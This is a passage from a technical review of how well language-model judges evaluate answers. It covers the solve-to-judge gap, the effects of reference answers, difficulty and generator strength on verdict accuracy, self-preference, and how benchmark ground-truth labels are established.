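Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tried to separate solving from judging on a larger scale. They tested 11 judge models, from Gemma 3 4B to Llama 3.1 405B, on answers written by three generally weaker models. The 21 tasks, with 100 questions each, were 14 subjects from the multiple-choice test MMLU Pro, three sets of grade-school maths problems and four sets of chatbot comparisons. The judges assessed each answer on its own (pointwise).

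On MMLU Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 score of 91 on questions it had solved and 35 on questions it had failed. A gap can appear even if a model judges both groups equally well, because harder questions get more wrong responses. F1, computed here for accepting correct responses, depends on the share of responses that are correct. For example, a judge that accepts 90% of correct responses and 40% of incorrect ones has an F1 of 90 when 80% of the responses are correct and 51 when only 20% are.

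Lin and colleagues therefore recorded three yes-or-no variables for each item:

- G is 1 if the judge's own answer to the question is right.
- J is 1 if its verdict on the response is right.
- A is 1 if the response is right.

They then computed the partial correlation between G and J, which removes the linear effect of A from both:

r(G,J | A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²)].

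The product r(G,A) × r(J,A) is the correlation that G and J would have if A were their only connection. If r(G,J) is 0.45, r(G,A) is 0.40 and r(J,A) is 0.55, the product is 0.22 and the numerator is 0.45 − 0.22 = 0.23. The denominator is √(0.84 × 0.6975), or about 0.77, so the partial correlation is about 0.30, a third lower than the original correlation.

The main results are partial correlations for each of the 11 judges on MMLU Pro, the maths set GSM8K and the writing questions from MT-Bench. Of these 33 correlations, 25 were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. Those on MMLU Pro ranged from 0.13 to 0.29. Lin and colleagues conclude that a model's judging ability is largely independent of its ability to generate answers.

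The judges' tendency to call responses correct explains much of this pattern. They overstated the share of correct responses by 11 to 22 percentage points on MMLU Pro and by 23 to 36 points on the writing questions. A judge with this tendency does well on correct responses whether or not it knows the answer, but much worse on incorrect ones, including those to questions it has solved. *SLMJury* (2026) reports the same tendency in small models, where about 60–65% of the three best judges' errors came from accepting an incorrect answer. However, Claude 3 Sonnet erred the other way in Zeng and colleagues' maths test.

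### How weak is a correlation of 0.3?

"Largely independent" is too strong a reading of these numbers. Correlations between yes-or-no variables can reach 1 only if both have the same success rate. Suppose that a model solves 95% of questions and judges 90% correctly. Even if it misjudges every question it fails, another 5% of questions must be solved but misjudged. For success rates p and q, where p is the higher, the largest possible correlation is

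√[q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))],

which is about 0.69 for rates of 95% and 90%. This limit matters most on GSM8K, where the strong judges solve nearly everything. One judge solved every problem in a related maths set, so G never varied and the correlation, recorded as zero, was really undefined.

The limit can't account for all the low values. At success rates of 80% and 70%, it is still 0.76, far above anything in the MMLU Pro results. But a large practical difference can produce a low correlation. In the maths study, GPT-4's 42-point advantage on solved grade-school problems corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.18, because GPT-4 failed just 5% of them. One study can therefore report a strong association and another a weak correlation from similar data. If a model solves half the questions and judges 60% correctly, a correlation of 0.3 means it judges solved questions about 30 points more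 accurately than unsolved ones.

Controlling for A also lowers the result. The generator and the judge both fail more often on hard questions, so A partly measures difficulty, and controlling for it removes some of the tendency of solving and judging to fail together on those questions. This is sensible for testing whether knowing the answer helps in itself, but less so for predicting which verdicts will be wrong, because difficulty helps predict them.

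A partial correlation also averages over right and wrong responses. If a lenient judge accepts nearly every right response, solving the question can improve only its verdicts on wrong ones, so the average understates the benefit. Reporting the true positive and true negative rates separately for solved and unsolved questions would avoid this. The evidence from Lin and colleagues fits the more modest conclusion that solving a question makes a correct verdict more likely but far from certain.

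### Giving the judge its own answer

Lin and colleagues also tested a way to make judges use what they know. Their ordinary prompt already includes an instruction to solve the question before giving a verdict, but the judge can see the response while solving it. In their alternative, the judge first answers the question in a separate call, and that answer is then included in the judging prompt as the reference. This raised the partial correlations by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 now exceeded 0.5.

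Judges got much better at detecting wrong responses when their own answers were right. On MMLU Pro, their scores on these items rose from 0.46–0.75 to 0.78–0.97. But their verdicts got worse on questions they had answered wrongly. A judge that only compares the response with its own answer would reject correct responses to those questions.

| Judge's own answer | Response | Verdict | Is the verdict right? |
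|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Accept | Yes |
| Right | Wrong | Reject | Yes |
| Wrong | Right | Reject | No |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | Accept | No |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | Reject | Yes |

The method therefore links judging to solving almost by construction, so a higher correlation doesn't prove better judging. The link is stronger when there are fewer possible wrong answers. In the MT-Bench tasks, "solving" means choosing the better of two responses or calling a tie, and "judging" means deciding whether another model chose correctly. With only three options, two wrong choices will often be the same, which leaves few cases for the last row of the table. Correlation rose by an average of 0.52 on the MT-Bench writing questions, compared with 0.29 on MMLU Pro and 0.26 on GSM8K.

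The method's effect on accuracy depends on how often the judge's own answer is right. On MMLU Pro, the method beat the ordinary prompt for judges that solved more than half the questions. Lin and colleagues expect that threshold to differ between datasets, so before adopting the method, a team should measure how often the judge correctly answers questions from the team's own material.

A wrong reference does more damage than a single wrong verdict. If a team reuses it to grade twenty systems' responses to the same question, the judge will tend to reject the correct responses and accept those that share the reference's mistake. These errors favour systems that make the same mistakes as the judge, so they don't average out across systems.

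Judges follow references closely enough that an error in the reference is a serious risk. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied judges that check tool calls, the requests an AI agent sends to software such as a car rental service. The judge decides whether each value in the request, such as a vehicle ID, is correct. When the researchers replaced the correct value in a reference with a wrong one, the judges' acceptance rate fell by 15 to 57 percentage points for correct values and rose by 20 to 58 points for wrong values across two benchmarks.

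A judge may also reject a reference that contradicts its own answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studies this conflict in question answering. A reference that the judge wrote itself will seldom contradict that answer, so the judge is likely to follow the reference even when it is wrong.

Ma and colleagues also tested self-written references, which helped only a little. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct value above a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC rose by at most 3 points when the judge wrote its own reference from the shortened history it normally received, and by up to 22 points when a separate call, usually to a stronger model, wrote the reference from the full history. A reference helps mainly by supplying information that the judge lacked or hadn't worked out.

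One comparison in the same study nearly isolates the effect of answering first. Qwen3.8-27B judged proposed values on one benchmark, with the full history of each task. Its AUROC was 90.3 when it reasoned at length with the proposed value in view, and 96.0 when it first wrote a reference without seeing the value and then judged without further reasoning. In another test, a model endorsed wrong values up to six times as often when it could see the proposed value while writing the reference. A self-written reference should therefore come from a separate call that doesn't include the response.

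### The solve-to-judge gap

Pairwise judges also misjudge some answers to questions they can solve. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, define the solve-to-judge gap as P(J = 0 | G = 1), the share of a model's solved questions that it judges incorrectly. They had models of 7 and 32 billion parameters solve questions from MMLU-Pro, MATH and the graduate-level science test GPQA, then pick the correct response from a pair. The gap ranged from 14.9% to 35.2%, or from 13.9% to 37.3% in the study's more detailed results.

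In one of their examples, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting x = 4 gives f(8) = 2, so the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B found this answer when it solved the problem. As a judge, it preferred a response that halved the 4 and got (2, 2), and it criticised the correct response.

When the prompt included the true answer, judging accuracy rose to between 93% and 97% for the 32-billion-parameter models and between 83% and 92% for the smaller ones. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that solving ability is the bottleneck in judging. But a judge given the true answer only has to compare final answers, which is easier than checking reasoning. The result shows that having the answer is nearly enough to judge these pairs, but not that the judges failed only because they couldn't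 find it.

The gap is also hard to interpret without the error rate on unsolved questions. The published figures are enough to calculate it, because overall accuracy is the weighted average of accuracy on solved and unsolved questions. The table gives the results, in percent, for Qwen2.5-7B and for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to reason by training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

| Model | Dataset | Questions solved | Correct verdicts on solved questions | Correct verdicts on unsolved questions |
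|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Pro | 53 | 66 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 66 | 66 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 32 | 56 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | MMLU-Pro | 82 | 83 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | MATH | 91 | 93 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | GPQA | 72 | 76 | 42 |

On MATH, Qwen2.5-7B has a gap of 34%, but it does no better on the problems it failed, so its ability to solve a problem seems not to affect its verdict. On GPQA, the larger model judges solved questions 34 points more accurately than unsolved ones, so its verdicts do depend on what it can solve. Its 42% on unsolved questions is below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps because it favours wrong responses that share its own mistake. Solving the problem helped neither model judge answers on MATH, where the errors may be visible without a full solution.

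Luck also inflates the gap. Sun and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1.0, which makes a model's output vary from run to run, and they don't describe sampling each question more than once. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing gets about a quarter of them right. If Qwen2.5-7B guesses whenever it can't solve a question, its score of 32% is consistent with solving about 9% of the questions and guessing another 23% correctly. It would then misjudge about half of those correct guesses. Even with perfect verdicts on the questions it could solve, its gap would be about 35%, most of the 44.5% that the study reports.

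The problem is smaller for models that solve most questions, and for maths problems without answer options. A fairer test would have the model solve each question several times and count it as solved only if the model is nearly always right. It would also have the model judge each question several times, because a judge that is right nine times in ten on a question will sometimes fail when tested only once.

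Sun and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B to close the gap. They prompted the model to solve the question and then judge the two responses, and rewarded it 0.5 for a correct solution plus 0.5 for a correct verdict. For questions with no checkable answer, a separate reward model determined whether the solution was closer in quality to the better response or the worse one.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy on pairs with a checkable answer | Solve-to-judge gap |
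|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% | 37.3% |
| Solving only | 53.4% | 44.5% |
| Judging only | 62.5% | 30.4% |
| Both | 65.5% | 21.1% |

Rewarding only the solution made judging worse, even though the model had to produce a verdict each time. Rewarding both the solution and the verdict worked best, and the improvement over rewarding the verdict alone suggests that a model can learn to connect its own solution to its verdict. The gain in accuracy is better supported than the narrowing of the gap, which could also have happened because the trained model solved a different set of questions. The study gives no separate solving score for that model.

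### Judging what a model can't repair

Many requests to chatbots have no single final answer, so it is unclear what solving them would mean. A possible substitute for solving them is repairing a faulty response. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) started with 500 difficult requests, mostly about code and maths, and answers from OpenAI's o3. Gemini 3 Flash then inserted errors into the answers, for example by deleting the condition that limits a database command to inactive accounts. Two models then revised each faulty answer, once with simulated user feedback explaining the fix and once without.

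The small model Qwen3-8B revised faulty answers with and without feedback. In 574 pairs of revisions, only the one made with feedback removed the error, so it was the correct choice. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash judge these pairs and grouped them by how well Gemini had repaired the same faulty answers itself. Gemini chose correctly in 87.7% of the pairs where it had managed the repair with or without feedback, and in 72.2% of those where it had needed feedback. Gemini was not judging its own work, because Qwen3-8B wrote both revisions.

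The 15.5-point difference suggests that weaknesses in repairing and judging overlap. The inability to repair may not be the cause, since subtle errors are harder both to fix and to notice. The labels also depend on another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was given the correct fix and assessed whether each revision had removed the error. Its assessments agreed well with those of human annotators on the inserted errors (Cohen's κ of 0.81). On real user conversations κ was only 0.24, so the even lower judging accuracy that Don-Yehiya and colleagues report there is much less reliable.

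Lack of knowledge can't explain all of these failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred o3's original answer to the corrupted copy in 97–99% of cases, when the inserted error was almost the only difference. But when it compared two revisions by Gemini 3 Flash, of which only the one made with feedback had fixed the error, it chose correctly just 54.6% of the time. It could probably have recognised many of these errors on their own but overlooked them among the other changes.

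A somewhat stronger judge didn't help on those pairs, since Gemini 3 Flash scored 54.4% on its own revisions. A much stronger judge helped with Qwen3-8B's revisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 68% for Qwen3-8B itself.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) found a similar pattern in difficult science problems. It used language models to look for solutions that reach the right answer by a shortcut, without the analysis the problem was meant to test. The judges tended to miss shortcuts in problems they could not solve, so the study treats its count of shortcuts as a lower bound.

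## What makes a response hard to judge

Some answers are easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but confirming that 89 and 97 work takes one multiplication. Some optimisation problems have certificates, extra numbers that come with a solution and let a reader confirm that no better one exists. A model could judge answers to questions like these well even if it couldn't solve them, but not every question is so easy to check.

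Most responses have no short check, though. To reject a wrong probability, for example, a judge usually has to work out the right one. Even when a short check exists, a language model still has to carry it out correctly.

West, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued nearly the opposite in *The Generative AI Paradox*. Models learn directly to produce expert-like text, so they may be able to write things they don't understand. The researchers compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, including dialogue, reading comprehension and summarisation. They tested both writing a response and choosing the correct one from a list. On 10 of the datasets, at least one model beat people at writing but did worse than them at choosing.

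The claim is that models judge worse than people who write equally well, not that models judge worse than they write. The study is weak evidence about individual people, because the human "writing" scores came from the datasets' existing answers, which were not written by the people who did the judging.

A judge's accuracy can depend heavily on the kind of mistakes it has to catch. In a news summarisation task, GPT-4 picked the correct summary 100% of the time when the alternatives were off-topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People's accuracy stayed high in both cases.

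### The generation-verification gap

Researchers often call the advantage of checking over solving the generation-verification gap, but they measure it in different ways. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it by what a judge adds as a filter. A model writes many answers, a judge scores them, and the gap is the accuracy of the answers that pass minus the accuracy of all the answers. If a model answers a question correctly with probability a, and the judge simply accepts or rejects, the gap for that question is

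a × TPR / (a × TPR + (1 − a) × (1 − TNR)) − a.

If half of the generator's answers are correct (a = 0.5) and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.4, 60% of the answers it accepts are correct, so the gap is 10 percentage points. The gap is positive whenever the judge accepts a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones (TPR + TNR > 1). It can be small because the judge is poor or because the generator is strong. If the generator is right 99% of the time, the gap can't exceed one point.

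Song and colleagues had models filter their own answers to 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles. Checking a finished puzzle only requires looking for repeated digits, so filtering should improve accuracy a lot. It raised the largest Qwen2 model's accuracy from 9% to about 26%. The three smaller Qwen2 models gained nothing, because even an easy check only helps a model that can perform it. Song and colleagues suspect that models see plenty of maths marking in their training data but little Sudoku checking.

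On trivia questions, filtering changed the Qwen2 models' accuracy by less than one point at every size, even though the largest answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues argue that checking adds no information here because a model has either learned a fact or it hasn't.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that models can recognise facts they can't recall. They trained eight open models on sentences containing invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models could confirm a fact before they could give it as an answer, and later training on unrelated facts damaged recall more than recognition. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap. It was right 50% of the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, but it accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

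Some of that difference arises because yes-or-no questions are easier to guess. A model that produced half the scores correctly and guessed the rest at random would average 75% on them. GPT-5.4 averaged 84%, so it recognised some scores it couldn't recall, but fewer than the raw figures suggest.

The wrong answers also differed between the two studies. In Song and colleagues' study, models had to reject their own mistakes, to which they had already assigned enough probability to generate them. Davidson and colleagues supplied altered values instead. This difference may partly explain why only one study found a gap for facts.

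Wrong answers that were true at another time are especially hard to reject. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one. Similarly, frontier models were less likely to reject a wrong song for a given position on the weekly Billboard chart if it had held that position a week earlier or later. More reasoning effort didn't close the gap between recall and recognition. A judge of answers that change over time probably needs a reference that includes dates.

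### Hard questions and strong generators

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of what makes responses hard to judge. It uses 4,444 questions from 12 benchmarks in maths, general knowledge and reasoning about short texts. Fourteen open models and GPT-4o each answered every question 64 times, and the average share of correct answers set the question's difficulty. The same 15 models then judged samples of one another's responses, one response at a time and without reference answers.

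Judges accepted correct responses more often on easier questions, but how often they rejected wrong ones did not vary consistently with difficulty. One of GPT-4o's mistakes suggests why. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball to hers. Before Bob's move, his bag holds six balls, two of them the same colour. The two bags end up with the same contents if he moves either of those two to Alice's bag, so the probability of matching bags is 2/6, or 1/3.

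A small model gave this answer. As the judge, GPT-4o first counted two of the six balls as favourable, matching the answer, but then counted only one particular ball. It calculated a probability of 1/5 and rejected the correct response.

To see how common such cases were, Zhou and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1 mini, search GPT-4o's explanations for mistakes in solving the problem. On hard questions, it found one in 39.1% of the wrong rejections, which leaves about 60% to other causes. It may have overcounted, because it was told to count any false mathematical or logical claim as a mistake once GPT-4o had revealed its own view of the answer.

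A judge with a wrong answer of its own can still reject responses that are wrong in a different way, which would explain why difficulty has little effect on the true negative rate. This works less well with few answer options. Suppose that a judge always picks a wrong option out of k and rejects every response that disagrees with it. Its true positive rate is 0. If wrong choices are random, its true negative rate is (k − 2)/(k − 1), and its balanced accuracy is

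(k − 2) / (2(k − 1)).

That is 25% with three options and 44% with ten. Zhou and colleagues found that judges fell below 50% on hard text-reasoning questions, which had three or four options. They did not find this in maths, where answers are open-ended, or on the ten-option knowledge questions.

Zhou and colleagues found that, unlike non-reasoning models, two Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict rejected wrong responses more reliably on easier questions. A team that uses a reasoning model as its judge should therefore expect question difficulty to affect both how often the judge accepts correct responses and how often it rejects wrong ones.

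How often judges caught errors depended heavily on which model had written the response. In maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison covers only questions that every generator had answered wrongly at least once, so the gap isn't due to strong models failing only on harder questions. Qwen3-32B comes from the same developer as the judge, so similarities between the two models may have contributed, but nearly all the judges showed the same decline.

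Weak generators often make errors that are visible in the response itself. Llama 3.1 8B was given a question about the probability that two random choices from the first six primes have an even sum. It correctly wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted those cases as even and concluded that the probability was 1. The correct answer is 13/18. A judge can catch this contradiction without solving the problem.

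When strong generators fail, they are more likely than weak ones to have missed a case early and then reasoned consistently from the mistake. A judge that reads such a solution line by line may find nothing wrong unless it thinks of the missing case itself. In a large sample of wrong responses, GPT-4.1 mini found fewer contradictions, arithmetic slips and missing answers in those from stronger generators.

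Mistakes in the answer keys could also contribute. If a key is wrong, a strong generator is more likely than a weak one to give the true answer, and a judge that accepts it will appear to have missed an error. This probably can't explain a fall as large as that from 68% to 17%. Still, a judge's true negative rate on a weak model's responses is a poor predictor of its rate on a strong model's.

The decline also limits how much a judge can improve a strong generator by filtering. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Google's Gemma 2 27B was 10.3 points more accurate than the 9B version. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. The strongest generators gained little because GPT-4o caught so few of their errors. GPT-4o was also not much more useful than the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B for filtering these generators' responses.

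### Where solving ability matters

Across all the questions, Zhou and colleagues found the familiar strong correlation between a model's solving score and its accuracy as a judge, but the pattern changed when they split the questions by difficulty.

On medium questions, which the models got right 40–50% of the time, the relationship between solving and judging skill was nearly linear, with a correlation above 0.9, so better solvers were quite reliably better judges.

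On the easiest questions, solving scores are all close to 100%, so they no longer help distinguish between judges. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest maths problems, but their balanced accuracy as judges differed by about 10 points. One may have been better at noticing subtle errors, which a solving score doesn't measure.

On hard questions, models that were better at solving were little better at judging. Their balanced accuracy as judges levelled off at around 65% in maths and barely rose in the other two areas. In one group of hard maths problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both judged with roughly 70% accuracy.

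Zhou and colleagues call this pattern "threshold-limited" and suggest that solving ability starts to help only once it is high enough. But none of their models got past such a threshold, so the improvement beyond the plateau they observed is a conjecture. Today's leading models solve many more of these problems and could be used to test it.

### Giving the judge a correct reference

If judges go wrong because they don't know the answer, giving them a correct reference answer should help. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels* with 160 business and finance questions, for which professionals wrote both the questions and reference answers, and 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human annotators marked the responses as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then acted as judges.

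The table gives Cohen's κ between three of the judges and the annotators when the judge had to pick the correct response from a pair.

| Judge | Judge's own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
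| Qwen2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o agreed with the annotators far less on questions it had answered wrongly. A correct reference raised its agreement on the same pairs from 0.30 to 0.83, so much of the difficulty came from not having the answer. The lower agreement alone would not have shown this, since those responses could have been hard for anyone to judge. The smaller Qwen2.5 7B with human references could also judge better than GPT-4o without them.

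The annotators saw the same human-written answers while marking the responses, which may have inflated the agreement, though a separate comparison suggests a small effect. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, κ across the judges was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, which people had verified. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that correctness matters more than who wrote the reference, so a team can have a model draft the answers and ask experts to check them.

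Reference answers need to be checked. GPT-4 wrote the ones that MT-Bench supplies for the 40 maths and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 were either wrong or reached the right answer through invalid reasoning.

Even a correct reference may be incomplete. A question can have several acceptable answers, or a response can be right but less specific than the reference. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges given only references assign low scores to correct answers that the references omit. Averaging several judges doesn't help, because they all make the same error.

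### When judges prefer their own responses

A judge may be right to prefer its own responses, since a strong model's responses are often better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated justified from harmful self-preference in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* by using maths, knowledge and coding questions with checkable answers. Eleven judges compared their own responses with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The key results come from pairs in which exactly one response was correct.

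Most self-preference in the strongest judges was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own response to one of these maths problems, that response was the correct one 96.6% of the time. On knowledge and coding tasks, the figures for the largest Qwen and Llama models were between 81% and 89%.

These percentages are weak evidence of how carefully the judge compared the responses. Suppose a model wrote the correct response in 90% of the pairs and always voted for its own response, ignoring the other. Then 90% of its votes would be justified.

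Chen and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.71 to 0.90 between solving and judging accuracy, which has the same problem. Each pair includes the judge's own response, so a judge that always picked its own would become more accurate as its solving improved. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that good solvers make good judges.

When its own response was wrong and the other was right, Qwen2.5-72B still preferred its own in 86% of pairs in maths and 73% in general knowledge, whereas choosing at random would have produced this error in about 50%. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they tended to prefer their own response more often than weaker models did. This trend was less clear in coding.

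Chen and colleagues call a judge's preference for its own wrong answer harmful self-preference, but their measure can't distinguish favouritism from a mistake about which answer is correct. A model that has solved a problem wrongly would probably also prefer the same wrong answer from another model. To isolate favouritism, researchers would need to show the judge the same mistake in a response it hadn't written.

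Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted their own wrong responses more often than wrong responses they hadn't written. The gap shrank but didn't disappear when the judges had a human-written reference, so not knowing the answer seems to explain some self-preference but perhaps not all of it. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, judges also showed less harmful self-preference when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

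### Training a model to judge

Developers can also train a model to judge without making it a much better solver. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves this is possible for one type of evaluator, the implicit reward model, which scores a response by how much training has raised the model's probability of writing it. Such a model can score every correct response above every wrong one by a fixed margin, even if its probability of writing a correct response grows by no more than a constant factor.

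The reason is that the score depends on how many times more likely training makes a solution. If training makes the correct solutions to a problem ten times as likely, their scores can all stand out from those of the wrong ones. But if the model's chance of writing a correct solution was one in a million, it is now one in 100,000, and the model will still almost never solve the problem.

The specialised maths models that could hardly grade and the S2J training experiment both suggest that practice at solving problems doesn't reliably improve judging either.

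On JudgeBench, Skywork's 8B reward model scored 62.29% and the prompted Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.86%. Specialised training may not explain the whole gap, because only the prompted judge could lose points for giving inconsistent verdicts when the order of the responses was swapped.

How much of the 21-point difference comes from this depends on how often the prompted judge reversed its verdict when the order changed. Ignoring ties, a judge that reverses itself on a pair is right in one order and wrong in the other, so in a test with one random order per pair, it would get half of those pairs right on average. If Llama had reversed itself on 20% of the pairs, it would score about 51% in such a test, 11 points behind the reward model. If it had reversed itself on 43% of them, the two would be level.

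Skywork's critique-writing model is better evidence that training helped, because it beat the prompted Llama under the same two-order rule.

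## Establishing the correct verdict for each item

The verdicts that a meta-evaluation treats as correct can come from a checkable answer, experts, people's preferences or a stronger model. These sources differ enormously in cost, and each produces its own typical errors, which can make an evaluator look better or worse than it is.

### Checkable answers and unit tests

The easiest way to get an objective verdict is to compare a response's final answer with a key or, for code, to run it on unit tests, which are inputs with known outputs. Once the key or the tests exist, a program can label thousands of responses with little further effort. But a response can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and code can pass every test and still fail on an input that the tests leave out.

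*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) describes three datasets modelled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. One contains 400 short-answer problems, some of which experts adapted from proof problems. For example, a problem that originally asked for a proof that a certain angle is 45° now asks for the size of the angle divided by 3. A model that guesses 45° from a sketch can answer 15 and get full credit without proving anything. An evaluator that rejected this response for its missing argument would be wrong according to the answer key.

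Answer keys also produce false "incorrect" labels when a response gives the right answer in an unexpected form. If the key has (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞) and the response has "all real numbers except −4", a program that compares text will reject it. Some builders use only questions whose answers are numbers or expressions that algebra software can compare, which rules out many good questions. Luong and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare responses with the key instead. On 800 responses that people had also marked, it made nine mistakes, rejecting eight right answers and accepting one wrong one.

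An error rate of about 1% is low, but one-sided errors like these can make an evaluator look too lenient. Suppose 500 of 1,000 responses are correct and the answer check labels 25 of them incorrect. A perfect evaluator accepts those 25, so its measured true negative rate is 500/525, or 95%, even though it never accepted a wrong response.

### Experts who read the whole solution

Benchmark builders usually rely on experts to label reasoning as well as answers. Luong and colleagues' IMO-GradingBench contains 1,000 model-written solutions to Olympiad-level problems, each marked from 0 to 7 by human experts. The benchmark groups these marks into four categories: correct (7), almost correct (4–6), partial (1–3) and incorrect (0). Evaluators see only the problem and the solution. The categories are about equally common, so guessing would be about 25% accurate. OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate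 of five models from 2025, at 54.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44.3%.

Some of the difficulty comes from the labels, because solutions worth 3 and 4 points fall into different categories and experts often differ by a point. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, two annotators independently marked 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Their marks were identical for 58% of the solutions and within one point for 85%. Their quadratic weighted kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, was 0.76. None of the 20 models in the study agreed with the human marks that well. Still, an evaluator that gave the same mark as one expert 58% of the time would match that expert as often as the other expert did.

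Labels for individual steps take even more work. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent Olympiad-level problems. Fifty-two annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, labelled all 1,860 steps. Each solution went through an initial annotation and three rounds of review. Grading took an average of 90 minutes per solution and reviewing took 63, for a total of about 510 hours. The paper's account of the annotation gives no agreement rate, so it is hard to say how much noise remains in the labels.

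The table shows the balanced accuracy, in percent, of five of the 29 evaluators they tested.

| Evaluator | Whole solution | Every step | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.7 | 86.5 | 70.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7 | 83.4 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.9 | 78.1 | 64.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.2 | 70.6 | 53.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.0 | 54.3 | 49.4 |

Weak evaluators approved almost everything. Llama accepted 98% of correct steps but also 90% of incorrect ones. The published rates imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions are entirely correct, so one wrong label among them can shift an evaluator's true positive rate by more than 2 points.

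Step labels also depend on the annotators' rules. In this dataset, a step that relies on an earlier mistake counts as incorrect even if it is otherwise sound, and the evaluators' prompts included that rule. When a proof leaves out a case, no written step contains the mistake, so annotators had to mark the conclusion as incorrect. The prompts did not include this rule, so an evaluator could notice the missing case but lose credit for blaming the step that divided the problem into cases. Builders can avoid this by giving evaluators the same rules as the annotators.

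Experts can also wrongly reject a proof that uses results they don't know. For *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proofs, several people independently graded the answers to 18 questions. Some disagreements arose because one grader didn't know that a theorem cited in the solution existed and applied, and so marked the solution incorrect. Graders who doubt a cited result should look it up before they reject the proof.

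Proof checkers avoid this problem. Lean, Coq and Isabelle are formal languages in which software confirms that every inference is valid. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* notes that benchmarks of formal proofs already take their verdicts from this software. But the three proof-grading datasets above contain proofs in ordinary prose, and people labeled them.

Someone has to translate a prose proof into a formal language before a machine can check it, and the translator may repair a gap along the way. A successful check therefore shows that the theorem is true, but not that the original argument was complete. A failed translation is only weak evidence against the argument, since the translator may be at fault. If a response is already a formal proof, a language model is hardly needed to judge its validity.

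### Human preferences

Stories, advice and conversation have no answer key, so benchmark builders ask people to rate responses or choose between them. The resulting labels record what those people preferred. Bavaresco and colleagues' JUDGE-BENCH (unrelated to JudgeBench) collects 20 human-annotated datasets with over 70,000 items in total. For some datasets, the researchers also measured how well a single rater agreed with the group's combined rating.

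This human baseline helps show whether noisy labels explain a judge's low score. On the safety ratings where GPT-4o's κ was −0.24, a single rater reached only 0.27, so even a good judge would have had difficulty scoring well. On a dataset about inferential strategies, GPT-4o scored 0.42 and single raters 1.0, so noisy labels can't explain its low score. A judge can exceed the baseline, which Bavaresco and colleagues call an upper bound, because a combined rating is less noisy than one person's. GPT-4o's scores for recipes correlated at 0.78 with the combined ratings, compared with 0.65 for a single rater.

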